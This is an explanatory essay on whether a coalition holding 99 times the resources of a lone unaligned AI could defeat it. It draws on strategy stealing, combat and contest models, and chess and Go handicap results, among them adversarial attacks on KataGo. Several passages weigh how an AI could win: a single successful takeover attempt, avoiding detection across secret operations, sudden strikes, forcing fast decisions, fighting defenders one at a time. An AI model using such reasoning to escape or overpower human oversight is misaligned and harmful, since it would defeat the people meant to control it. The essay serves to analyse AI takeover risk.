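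Stopping the AI also leads to a better result than matching it, because the AI still ends up with 1% of the influence under perfect copying but has none after a successful shutdown. However, symmetry no longer guarantees the coalition's success, and the coalition has to find the AI and agree to act before a threat makes action too dangerous. Steven Byrnes doubts that people would let friendly AIs take the drastic steps this might require. Carlsmith also fears going too far, because a system strong enough to suppress every dangerous competitor could become a tyranny or stop the world from changing at all.

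### Wei Dai's objection about corrigible AI

Many researchers hope to build corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off and does not pursue grand plans of its own. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, argued in the discussion of Christiano's post that corrigibility conflicts with strategy stealing, because an AI that defers to users who make mistakes will do worse than one that plans freely for the long term. For example, users may fail to understand a subtle strategy and so be unable to approve it. An unaligned AI would also look for human errors to exploit.

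Christiano replied that the user could tell the AI to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than something as narrow as "start a car company", and the AI would then use all its knowledge of how to acquire influence. In his scheme, developers train the AI they deploy to imitate or satisfy an even smarter AI, whose judgements about which resources are useful reflect everything the unaligned AI knows, so the human doesn't have to understand why a particular resource matters.

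Dai was not satisfied, because Christiano's earlier writing had described corrigible AIs as serving much narrower wishes, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected that Christiano was using a narrow meaning of "short-term preferences" when arguing that the AI would be safe and a broad one when arguing that it could compete. Christiano answered that he meant the preferences people would have after careful reflection, and that the narrow designs were only steps in training a more capable system.

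In Dai's chess example, a weak player facing a superhuman program may know that the program is gaining better positions, but this knowledge doesn't help unless the player hands every decision to a program of their own. Christiano's answer works to the extent that people in a real conflict are willing to let their AIs make every decision. If they insist on understanding each move first, the coalition will act more slowly and pass up its best plans. It would then be less effective per unit of resources than its opponent, even if its AIs were equally intelligent.

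### Where the capability gap enters

Christiano's argument assumes that each of the 99 groups is as effective as the AI, so there is no capability gap. It shows why a clever plan should not beat 99 equally clever opponents, but does not cover an AI that is much smarter than any of them. The argument from superior intelligence covers that case but leaves out the resource ratio.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* identifies two ways in which a competitor's greater ability can prevent a side with more resources from copying its strategy. Its example is a hedge fund that starts with $1 million and accidentally gives $100,000 to a competitor. If the fund splits its remaining $900,000 into nine smaller funds that each copy the competitor, it should keep 90% of the money. But the fund may be unable to work out what the competitor is doing. Or it may know the strategy but be unable to carry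 it out, because the strategy involves training an AI model and the fund has no competent engineers.

More detailed knowledge can make up for missing skill. With the competitor's code and data, the fund could run the same strategy without understanding it, while knowing only that the competitor trains a model is of little use. Similarly, a coalition that stole a copy of the lone AI might close much of the gap at once, if it could control the copy. Research into how AI models reach their decisions could also help if it lets people extract a good strategy without running an untrustworthy system.

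Even a modest gap in growth rates matters more the longer it lasts. Suppose the lone AI triples its resources every year while the coalition doubles its own. The ratio of the coalition's resources to the AI's then falls by a third each year, so a coalition that starts with a 99-to-1 lead loses it in a little over eleven years.

Taylor's theorem can allow for a smarter opponent, but only with an extra assumption. Suppose the AI can do exactly what κ ordinary groups of its size could do together. It then counts as κ players, and the coalition has 99 players out of 99 + κ. If κ is 9, the coalition has about 92% of the players and can guarantee itself that share of the prize. If κ is 99, it has half the players and can guarantee itself half the prize. If κ is above 99, the coalition is the minority, and Theorem 2 no longer guarantees it anything.

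It is hard to justify a value for κ. It could be 3 in manufacturing and 1,000 in hacking, and the 99 groups might interfere with each other, making their combined strength less than the sum of their individual strengths. If the AI can do something that no number of ordinary groups could do, as MIRI expects, no finite κ describes it.

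## Formulas for trading quality against quantity

Counting a smarter AI as κ ordinary groups is one way to trade quality against quantity. Military theorists, economists and statisticians have others. A lone AI facing a coalition with 99 times its resources needs to be about 10 times as capable under one set of assumptions and almost 10,000 times as capable under another.

### Lanchester's laws of combat

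In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for how fast two armies destroy each other. The smaller side has *x* units, each destroying enemy units at a rate α, and the larger side has *y* units, each doing so at a rate β.

The square law describes a battle in which every unit can aim at the enemy at the same time, as with tanks in open country. Each side's losses then depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it:

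$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\beta y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -\alpha x$$

Dividing the first equation by the second gives αx dx = βy dy, and integrating both sides gives

$$\alpha x^2 - \beta y^2 = \text{constant}$$

If this quantity is positive at the start, it stays positive, so only *y* can reach zero and the smaller side wins. This requires α/β to be greater than (*y*/*x*)². A side outnumbered 10 to 1 therefore needs units more than 100 times as effective, and a side outnumbered 99 to 1 needs units more than 9,801 times as effective. The ratio is squared because a larger army does more damage and also takes longer to wear down.

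The linear law fits hand-to-hand fighting, where extra soldiers cannot reach the enemy, and artillery fired blindly into an area. Blind fire hits more when there are more targets, so losses depend on both sides' numbers:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\beta xy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -\alpha xy$$

The same division now gives α dx = β dy, so αx − βy stays constant, and α/β only has to be greater than *y*/*x*. The smaller side needs more than 10 times the effectiveness when outnumbered 10 to 1, and more than 99 times when outnumbered 99 to 1.

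A smaller side can reduce its disadvantage under the square law by fighting its opponents separately. In an example from MacKay's *Lanchester combat models* (2005), one army is half the size of the other, but its units are three times as effective. If 100 of them fight 200 opponents at once, they all die and 100 opponents survive. If they fight 100 opponents and then the other 100, they win with about 58 units left. By the same arithmetic, a lone AI fighting 99 equal members of a coalition one at a time would need to be 99 times as effective as each member, instead of 9,801 times. A company that guards only its own servers gives the AI this opportunity.

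Very large armies may also be unable to use their full numbers. MacKay considers a few highly effective units fighting a crowd of opponents. The few find targets easily, while the crowd cannot use all its weapons at once. Suppose the few are outnumbered 99 to 1, but each is 990 times as effective as an opponent. The few lose under the square law, but in MacKay's version the crowd has shrunk to 0.7% of its original size by the time the few have lost half their number.

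The result also depends on whether a unit is better at attacking, at surviving, or at both. MacKay criticises a common military shortcut that counts a tank as, say, 30 soldiers. A tank that shoots like 30 soldiers is still a single target, so under the square law it is worth fewer than 30. If a unit were κ times as good at destroying enemies and also κ times as hard to destroy, the ratio α/β would be κ², and κ = 99 would be enough for parity even under the square law. A lone AI that is very good at attacking but runs in one ordinary data centre has only the first of these advantages.

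### How well Lanchester's laws fit real battles

Lanchester's laws fit real battles badly, on the whole. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reports that after more than ninety years of attempts, nobody had validated them for complex land battles. Some of the best daily records come from Kursk, the German-Soviet tank battle of 1943. In one analysis that the paper reviews, which counted only the troops fighting on each day, the linear law explained 62% of the variation in losses and the square law 29%. Both figures rose to about 80% when the analysts split the battle into four phases, but a model that simply used the average losses in each phase also explained about 80%. Using other measures of strength, Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that no basic law fitted either battle well or consistently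 beat the rest.

Pincombe and colleagues found that the Soviets lost more soldiers per German loss on days when they had a bigger advantage in numbers, which is the opposite of what the square law implies. For most of the battle, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day was also unrelated to how many German soldiers were fighting. Commanders may have sent extra troops where they expected heavy losses, though Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern.

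Results from other wars are mixed. *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain* (Johnson and MacKay, 2011) found that the ratio of losses in that battle did not depend significantly on the ratio of forces. *Mass action models of Falklands War battles* (Pincombe and Pincombe, 2016) found that the best model of this type explained only 10% of the variation for six battles. In *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), the square law did much better at Iwo Jima than at Kursk, where its predictions were worse than guessing the average.

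The poor fits are not very surprising, because the equations describe one continuous fight and real battles are often a series of small engagements. But the poor fits leave the exponent uncertain. If the smaller side needs to be (*y*/*x*)ⁿ times as effective, *n* is 2 under the square law and 1 under the linear law. The Russian theorist M. Osipov, who derived similar equations in 1915, proposed 3/2 for large battles, and an analysis of many battles that MacKay cites implies about 0.7. At 99 to 1, the smaller side would need to be 9,801 times as effective under the square law, 985 times with Osipov's exponent, 99 times under the linear law and about 25 times with an exponent of 0.7. MacKay considers such fitted exponents of little use for predicting any particular battle.

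Lanchester's equations also leave no room for luck, since the side that starts ahead always wins. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (Liang and Zhong, 2025) adds random fluctuations to the square law and uses the modified law to examine the old rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's force. The paper finds that the rule holds only for some combinations of relative effectiveness and willingness to accept losses.

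### The Tullock contest

Economists usually start from the chance of winning. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the standard formula in 1980 to study how people compete for political favours, and others have since applied it to lawsuits, sport and war. If the lone AI commits resources *x* and the coalition commits *y*, the AI's chance of winning is

$$P = \frac{q\,x^r}{q\,x^r + y^r}$$

Here *q* is the AI's advantage in quality, and *r* measures how strongly the result depends on resources. The AI has an even chance of winning when *q* = (*y*/*x*)ʳ, so if *r* = 1 and the coalition has 99 times the AI's resources, the AI needs *q* = 99. With equal resources, an AI with the same *q* would win 99% of contests, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 800 points. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) uses a more general form, in which each contestant has its own *q* and *r*.

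| Exponent *r* | *q* needed for an even chance | AI's chance if *q* = 1 | If *q* = 10 | If *q* = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 10 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 | 99 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 9,801 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

An exponent *r* below 1 helps the poorer side, because the coalition's extra resources add less and less. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, describe contests with a low exponent as noisy. As *r* approaches zero, resources stop mattering and the contest becomes a lottery. As *r* grows without limit, the side with more resources always wins, for any fixed *q*.

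These results depend on where quality enters the formula. If being κ times as capable is equivalent to having κ times the resources, the AI's strength is (κ*x*)ʳ and parity requires κ = 99 for any *r*. The exponent then affects only how quickly the odds change as κ moves away from 99.

Tullock's formula depends only on the ratio of the two sides' resources, so 1 against 99 gives the same odds as 1,000 against 99,000. A rival formula uses the difference between the two sides' resources, as the Elo formula does with ratings. Hwang compared the two formulas on battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War, and says there is no consensus about which is more realistic. Jia and Skaperdas found few attempts to estimate either from data.

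Tullock's formula also assumes that one side always wins. Jia and Skaperdas describe a version that allows stalemates by multiplying the opponent's strength by a number *c* greater than 1 when calculating each side's chance of winning. If *c* is 2, evenly matched sides each win a third of the time and draw the other third.

### Repeated attempts

If a conflict consists of *n* independent contests and a side wins each with probability *p*, its chance of winning all of them is *pⁿ*. A player who wins 91% of games has only about a 39% chance of winning ten in a row (0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.39), so the weaker player has about a 61% chance of winning at least once.

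If the weaker player needs to win a majority of rounds instead, repetition greatly reduces its chances. The stronger player wins a best-of-eleven match more than 99.9% of the time. Repetition most helps the side that needs only one success, which can be either the AI or the coalition. An AI preparing many takeover attempts, as MIRI imagines, needs only one to work. But an AI that needs to carry out 100 secret operations, each with a 99% chance of going unnoticed, has only a 37% chance of staying hidden throughout. The coalition then needs to detect only one operation, and its size helps because it can assign many investigators.

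These figures depend heavily on the games being independent. Suppose the weaker player still wins 9% of games on average, but on half of all days an unnoticed flaw in its strategy makes it lose every game, and on the other days it wins 18%. Its chance of winning at least one of ten games played on the same day falls from 61% to 43%, and playing more games that day cannot raise it above 50%. Copies of a single AI are especially likely to make correlated errors like these.

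### The best of many

A group searching for a new weapon, a vaccine or a flaw in a program needs one excellent result and a way to recognise it, so the quality of its average attempt hardly matters. In majority voting, by contrast, the group adopts its most popular answer.

Suppose the quality of attempts follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts reaches *z* standard deviations above the mean is

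$$1 - \Phi(z)^n$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of attempts that fall below *z*. On average, the best of a thousand attempts lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. To match a single mind that reliably performs at 6, a group needs about a billion attempts, because only one attempt in a billion is that good. Even then, its chance of success is about 63%.

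Each additional standard deviation multiplies the number of attempts needed by more than the last. Going from 5 to 6 standard deviations takes about 290 times as many attempts, and going from 6 to 7 takes nearly 800 times as many. The coalition's 99-to-1 advantage helps very little on this scale. The best of 99 attempts averages only 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a lone AI that usually performs better than that would win most such contests with a single attempt.

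This calculation is the most favourable to the lone AI, and it depends heavily on assuming that results follow a bell curve. If one attempt in 100 is ten times as good as a typical one, and one in 10,000 is a hundred times as good, extra attempts are worth far more, because the best of 99 is roughly ten times as good as a typical attempt. Discoveries and inventions may follow this pattern more closely than a bell curve.

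Comparing each side's best attempt is closely linked to the Tullock contest. If both sides' attempts come from the same distribution, whatever its shape, the best of all 100 is equally likely to be any of them. The side that makes one attempt therefore wins 1% of the time, which matches Tullock's formula with *q* = 1 and *r* = 1. Jia and Skaperdas describe a more general derivation along these lines. The link also gives *q* a concrete meaning, in that an AI with *q* = 99 has an even chance of beating the best of 99 ordinary attempts.

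### Compounding

In a slow contest, growth can matter more than starting resources. Suppose the lone AI doubles its resources every *T₁* years and the coalition doubles its own every *T₂* years. If the resource ratio starts at *R*, the AI catches up after

$$t = \frac{\log_2 R}{1/T_1 - 1/T_2}$$

years, provided *T₁* is shorter than *T₂*. For a ratio of 99, the top of the fraction is about 6.6. An AI that doubles yearly therefore overtakes a coalition that doubles every two years after about 13 years.

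| AI doubles every | Coalition doubles every | AI catches up after |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 years | 4.4 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 13 years |
| 1 year | 18 months | 20 years |
| 1 year | 14 months | 46 years |
| 1 year | 1 year | never |

The starting ratio matters much less than the difference between the growth rates. An AI that began with 0.01% of all resources instead of 1% would need about 27 years rather than 13. The coalition can narrow the difference in growth rates by copying the AI's technology. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives such copying as the strongest reason to doubt that a leading country could leave everyone else behind. Rivals can buy the leader's products and take them apart instead of making the discoveries themselves.

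Growth might also accelerate as an economy gets bigger, because more output pays for more AI workers, who produce more output. Forethought models this with the equation

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where *Y₀* is the starting size and *k* sets the speed. The growth rate is proportional to size, so with the same *k* a side that is 99 times larger starts out growing 99 times as fast, and its lead widens. The lone AI would need a *k* 99 times as large just to keep pace.

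Forethought concludes that a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, since the others could trade among themselves and grow as one bloc. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, but the same rise would take a side that started with 1% to only 8%. These models also leave out war, which could stop the AI long before it caught up.

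### Calcagni's model

Gianluca Calcagni, a mathematics graduate and IT consultant, proposed a model specifically about AI. In it, AIs working for hostile groups of people try to steal each other's coins, which stand for any valuable resource. One side runs *N* simple AIs, each with a probability *p* of stealing one coin per round. The other runs a single advanced AI with a probability *q* of stealing *C* coins per round (*q* here is not Tullock's measure of quality). On average, the simple AIs steal *N* × *p* coins per round and the advanced one steals *C* × *q*, so the side with the larger product does better.

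For example, 99 simple AIs that each have a 5% chance of stealing one coin per round steal 4.95 coins on average. An advanced AI with a 50% chance of stealing ten coins averages 5. These averages are almost equal, but the advanced AI gets nothing in half of all rounds, while the simple AIs almost always get something. If losing ten coins in one round would leave a side unable to pay for its computers, the advanced AI would have a 50% chance of ruining its opponent in a single round, compared with about 3% for the simple AIs. Calcagni therefore thinks that a sudden strike suits the advanced AI, while many simple AIs can wear an opponent down by attacking everywhere at once.

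Calcagni reaches no general verdict because the answer depends on four numbers that the model does not supply. The model does not specify how much a given lead in intelligence raises *q* or *C*, leaves out the cost of running each AI, and assumes that neither side can hide anything. Calcagni expects advanced AIs to do better where secrets exist, because they could set complicated traps. The assumption that cooperating AIs add up their Elo ratings is hard to defend, since two average club players rated 1,500 would together count as a 3,000-rated player, stronger than any human in history.

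### Which formula applies

Which law fits better depends partly on whether the larger side can use all its resources against the same target at once. Something like the square law is plausible if thousands of defenders can converge on one data centre, but the linear law is closer if each defender has to wait for an attack on its own systems. The lone AI also has better prospects if its skill protects it as well as making its attacks more effective.

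The number of successes each side needs is just as important. Lasting control of the world probably requires many successes, including taking over factories and power supplies and keeping them running. For research, one brilliant result can be enough, but only if someone can tell it from many bad ones. Compounding matters when a conflict lasts for years and both sides can reinvest their gains.

Total spending can change which side has the advantage even when the ratio of their resources stays the same. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe studied simple models of invasions and software attacks and found that growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender are equally likely to find any given flaw. If each finds 10% of them, the attacker can expect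 to know of about nine that the defender has missed. If each finds half, the number rises to 25, but if each finds 99%, it drops to about one. A coalition with the resources to find nearly every flaw would leave even a much cleverer attacker with little to use, at least in software, where defenders can repair the flaws they find.

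## Handicap games: how much material superior play can replace

The formulas above all need a value for quality. Chess players can measure such a value with handicap games, also called odds games, in which the stronger player starts without some pieces. If the two sides score equally, the missing pieces offset the gap in skill.

### titotal's experiment

titotal wanted to know which pieces Stockfish 14 would have to give up before a casual player could beat it. titotal's own rating was about 1,100 on the scale of the World Chess Federation (FIDE), and Stockfish's was about 3,549. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gives titotal one win in 1.3 million games. The games took place on the free website Lichess, against Stockfish's strongest setting there.

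| Pieces Stockfish gave up | titotal's lead in material | Result | Rating that would score the same with equal pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 30% | 9 wins in 10 games | about 3,900 |
| Two bishops | 18% | 2 wins in 4 games | about 3,550 |
| Rook | 14% | 1 win in about 50 games | about 2,750 |

By this measure, the queen was worth about 2,800 rating points to titotal. This estimate is very rough because it comes from ten games and applies the Elo formula to a rating gap far larger than any that anyone has tested it on.

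titotal's method was to avoid large mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. On the usual count, where a pawn is 1 point and a queen 9, titotal began with 39 points against 30. After both sides had lost their bishops and knights, the count was 27 against 18, so the lead had grown from 30% to 50% and Stockfish had fewer pieces left for setting traps. The extra rook was much less useful, since a rook usually stays in its corner until late in the game. For the first part of each game titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and by the time the rook came into play most of the lead had gone.

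titotal used these games to argue that intelligence cannot make up for every shortage of resources, and that a less intelligent, human-controlled AI might therefore beat a much smarter uncontrolled one. titotal did not claim to know how large the imbalance would have to be in a real conflict, but said that 30% more people would be far too few. The general conclusion has held up, but the finding that a queen is enough has not, because Stockfish is a poor program for this kind of game.

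### Why ordinary chess programs give odds badly

Stockfish chooses its moves as if the opponent will find the best replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses against the best replies, so its evaluation gives little preference to positions in which a human would probably go wrong. A blog post on Lichess, *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, compares this to rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks at random cannot be exploited, but gains nothing from an opponent who always plays rock. Playing paper every time wins more, but the opponent may notice and switch to scissors.

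Volunteers from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess project modelled on AlphaZero, have built a family of programs that take this risk. They began with a setting called contempt, which makes the program evaluate positions as if its opponent were the weaker player, so that it avoids exchanges and simple positions. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the first queen-odds version at only about 1,800 on Lichess's scale for games of moderate length. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) explains that the program played worse the more pieces it was missing, because its neural network had learned from normal games. Without its bishops, it played as if they were still on the board.

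The next improvement was to train networks specifically for handicap games. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes the programs and runs them on his home computers, writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network learned from 100,000 to 500,000 games. In these games, a strong program missing a piece played against a network that imitates human players. The two never swapped colours, so the new network learned to predict expert handicap play for one side and human play, including mistakes, for the other.

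Fine-tuning the network for odds games made a large difference. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an unofficial match in which the new network started without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds a move. The network won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. The best earlier result against grandmasters at this handicap and speed was by another program, Komodo, which won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10.

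The last major change was to the search, the part of the program that looks ahead. With an ordinary search, the program played better as it examined more positions, but only up to a point. Beyond that, it found the correct answer to each of its own traps and stopped setting them. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, fixed this by limiting how well the imaginary opponent can think. Whenever it is the opponent's turn in a line of play, the program examines a set number of continuations, *N*, in the normal way and counts how many times it tried each reply. It then freezes those counts. In all further searching, the opponent plays reply *a* with probability

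$$P(a) = \frac{N(a)}{N}$$

where *N*(*a*) is the number of times the program had tried that reply. Suppose the limit is 40, and the program spent 30 of its 40 visits on a natural-looking capture and 10 on the only good defence. However bad the capture turns out to be, the program goes on treating it as the reply it will face three times in four. It can therefore search very deeply for ways to punish the capture without also giving its opponent the benefit of that deep search.

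Joshi tested both kinds of search without a queen against the same opponent:

| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with the limited opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Against people online, the change was worth about 150 rating points. However, a program that expects mistakes sometimes makes moves that a careful opponent can refute at once. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Kaufman, 2025) gives the limit for queen odds as 40 positions, and Kaufman thinks this low figure probably explains the program's occasional gross blunders. Later versions use part of their computation for an ordinary search to catch most of these blunders.

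All these changes teach the program to refuse the exchanges on which titotal relied. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman (2025) answers a suggestion that such tricks work only on humans by pointing out that being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4 against any opponent. In the project's tests, the special networks also did far better than normal programs against networks that imitate humans. Kaufman expects a smaller advantage against traditional chess programs, which make different mistakes. This matters for a coalition whose AIs do much of its thinking, because an opponent that has studied human errors would have to learn the AIs' errors separately.

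### Results against masters and grandmasters

The best test so far took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes how 19 strong players played Leela in one room for prize money, under conditions meant to rule out cheating. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela moved at the speed of a fast game and played up to 12 opponents at once on a single graphics card.

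In 31 of the games, the program played without a rook, against opponents with an average rating of 2,166. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, the expected result for a player rated 2,321 with a full set of pieces. Against titled players, it won 9, drew 5 and lost 3. Most of the players were 12 to 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings, so the program may have done better than these figures suggest.

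Lichess scores the accuracy of each player's moves by comparing them with Stockfish's. Nobody in Jerusalem beat the program with an accuracy below 97%, and some lost with 90–92%. An extra rook should win easily in theory, but the players had to get through dozens of complicated positions, and one serious mistake could let the program back into the game.

In faster games, the world's best players have lost heavily. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest fast players alive, lost 14–2 to the program when it played without a knight. At rook odds he lost 9.5–4.5, although he moved first in eight of the fourteen games. Kaufman says Nakamura was surprised at how little the larger handicap helped him. Fabiano Caruana, then second in the official rankings, scored half a point in nine games at knight odds.

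In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game match against a version of Leela that gives up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that players at first had three minutes for the whole game, and that the program scored over 86% in the first 300 games. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games under the new rule, but only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong outscored the program, winning 20–14 after losing more games than he won on his first day. The runner-up scored 25 points against the program's 32. Wins against the program took more than 70 moves on average, and many players failed to win endings in which they were still a piece ahead.

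The next challenge opened on 21 March 2026, with the program missing both knights. The prize would go to the first player who had at least ten wins and was ahead overall, at three minutes a game with no added time. Kaufman thought two knights was a slightly larger handicap than queen for knight, but he still expected that only a player among the world's best at fast chess would win. One master, Kacper Drozdowski, had already beaten the program convincingly in practice games with the extra second.

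### Break-even ratings

The clearest way to express these results is as the human rating that would score 50% against each handicap.

| Pieces the program gives up | Time for each player | Break-even rating | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | about 2,600 | FIDE |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | about 2,400 | FIDE |
| Two knights | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | about 2,000 | FIDE |
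| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | about 2,900 | FIDE |
| Queen for knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | about 2,600 | FIDE |
| Queen | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | about 2,770 | Lichess fast games |

The figures for long games are Kaufman's estimates after Jerusalem. His estimate for two knights is the least reliable, because the five games played there suggested a rating below 1,850. The queen-odds figure comes from a survey of games in March and April 2025. It applies when the program moves first, but falls to about 2,610 when the human does. Lichess ratings are well above FIDE ratings. The difference was about 250 points in the queen-for-knight challenge, which would put the queen-odds figure at roughly 2,500 on the FIDE scale.

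Even with an extra queen, a player with titotal's Lichess rating for fast games, 1,200, would be over 1,500 points short of breaking even against the newer program and could expect to lose practically every game. With the same advantage, titotal won nine out of ten games against an older program that was already far better than any human at normal chess. The difference comes mostly from what the newer program has learned about its opponents.

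The programs are still improving. Kaufman reports in *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* that a new network added about 100 points in July 2025 at most handicaps where several pieces are missing but the queen remains. That December, a larger network added about 50 points at queen odds in tests against other programs.

### Fast games and unrepresentative players

Most of the data come from short games. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer since 1980, objects to the challenge, arguing that fast games prove nothing because it is too easy to overlook something simple. He asks for games of at least 30 minutes. Kaufman replied that few titled players will play long games for small prizes and that cheating is harder to detect in them. He advises readers to assume that any rating from fast games would be several hundred points lower in long ones.

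At rook odds, the program performed at 2,909 in fast games against members of the world's top 50 and at 2,321 in the slower Jerusalem games, so extra thinking time was worth an estimated 600 points to humans. Kaufman puts the usual difference between fast and slow chess at about 500, so time seems to matter slightly more when a player has a large advantage to protect.

In January 2025, while Caruana was losing almost every fast game at knight odds, the veteran grandmaster Joel Benjamin won a slow match at the same handicap by 4.5–3.5, according to a discussion in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass 2025). Benjamin won the first two games, lost one and drew five. After the third game, Kaufman let Leela examine 50% more positions per move, and it did better than Benjamin in the remaining games, though there were only five.

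In a real conflict, then, the smarter side would benefit from forcing quick decisions. This would hurt a coalition that depends on committees of people more than one whose AIs can respond by themselves.

Online results also have a selection problem. The blog post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* collected games from Lichess by handicap, rating and time allowed, and its author thinks the figures overstate the program's strength. People who start to win regularly get bored and stop, or move to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing find it interesting and keep playing. Many also copy the program's fast pace, which makes them play worse than they do against humans. A reader added that people may resign early because they can start another game at once. The author guesses that break-even ratings estimated from these games are a couple of hundred points too high. One user who played more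 than a thousand games distorted one of the results. The Jerusalem games avoid most of these problems because the players came for a fixed event and had a reason to try.

The records also mix beginners at handicap chess with people who have studied the program. The weaker side can also learn how its opponent plays, if it survives its first defeats. One reader of the post, with a Lichess rating of about 2,470, lost the first few games at queen odds, then worked out how to play against the program and had a score above 50% after about 70 games. Xiong said his earlier practice against the queen-odds program had helped him.

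### Why a handicap is worth more to stronger players

Kaufman, quoted by titotal, observes that the same piece is worth more rating points among stronger players. A knight is worth about 1,000 points when the weaker player is an international master, the title below grandmaster. Kaufman, rated about 2,400, broke even at knight odds with students rated about 1,800, so a knight was worth 600 points at that level. An 1,800 player can give a knight to someone rated 1,400, and a 1,100 player can give one to someone rated 900. For an average eight-year-old, a knight is worth perhaps 50 points, because weak players lose pieces by accident so often that one more or less hardly matters.

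The break-even ratings fit this pattern. If a top program plays normal chess at about 3,550, giving up one knight in a long game lowers its break-even rating by about 950 points. Giving up a second knight lowers it by only about 600 more, because the program is by then evenly matched with weaker players.

None of the formulas for trading quality against quantity allows for this, because they treat skill and resources as separate factors. In them, 99 times the resources multiplies a side's strength by the same amount whoever owns them. If conflict resembles chess in this respect, a coalition of humans alone might waste most of its advantage, as a child wastes an extra knight. Adding capable aligned AIs would then both narrow the capability gap and make each unit of the coalition's resources more effective.

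### Handicap stones in Go

Go players offset differences in strength by letting the weaker player start with extra stones on the board. In January 2018 Ke Jie, one of the best players in the world, took a two-stone handicap against Fine Art, a program from Tencent, and lost. In December 2019 Lee Sedol, who had lost to AlphaGo three years earlier, marked his retirement with three games against the South Korean program HanDol. He won the first with two stones, although HanDol received 7.5 points in compensation. He then lost an equal game and another with two stones.

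A Go player usually places a hundred or more stones in a game, so two extra stones add only a percent or two to the total. They are worth much more than that because they are placed before any others and influence the rest of the game. Counting pieces or stones is therefore a poor way to measure the size of an advantage, and the same must be true of a resource ratio of 99.

### How a weaker program beat superhuman Go programs

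A much weaker player can also beat a superhuman program by preparing for that one opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program only to defeat KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than any human. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs beat it easily. Training it took at most 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

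The attacking program wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, then surrounding the ring from outside. A competent human would see the danger, but KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and loses a large part of the board. People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, used it without computer help to win 14 out of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

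The attackers used nearly the same idea as the chess volunteers. Their program's search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, rather than assuming the best ones. In the discussion after Kaufman announced the millionth handicap game, Kolby McGowan, who helps train the chess networks, named the Go attack as a possible source of further improvements. This kind of prediction can help a weaker player make up for missing skill as well as a stronger player make up for missing material.

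KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that repair and two others: training the program repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different design. Some of the repairs stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers won 91% of games against KataGo with the added positions, 81% against the program that had faced repeated attacks, and 78% against the new design. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring.

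This is the best evidence from games that a coalition could beat something smarter than its members, but the attackers could consult KataGo's network as often as they liked and play vast numbers of practice games with no penalty for losing. A coalition could do that only if it had captured a copy of the lone AI or had access to a very similar system. The lone AI might find it easier to practise against the coalition's AIs, since companies sell access to theirs. If the coalition runs millions of copies of one model, a single flaw could defeat them all. Using several different models would give some protection. Without retraining, the attacking program beat other Go programs much less often than it beat KataGo, but people who understood the trick could adapt it to them.

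### The limit, and what the rules of a game leave out

Some handicaps are too large to overcome, however well the stronger side plays. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played only about 15 normal games of chess beat the program within about ten attempts when it was missing both bishops and both knights. The reader explained that superior search needs many possibilities to search through, and that after a few exchanges the program had so few pieces left that a novice could check each of its possible moves and avoid the traps.

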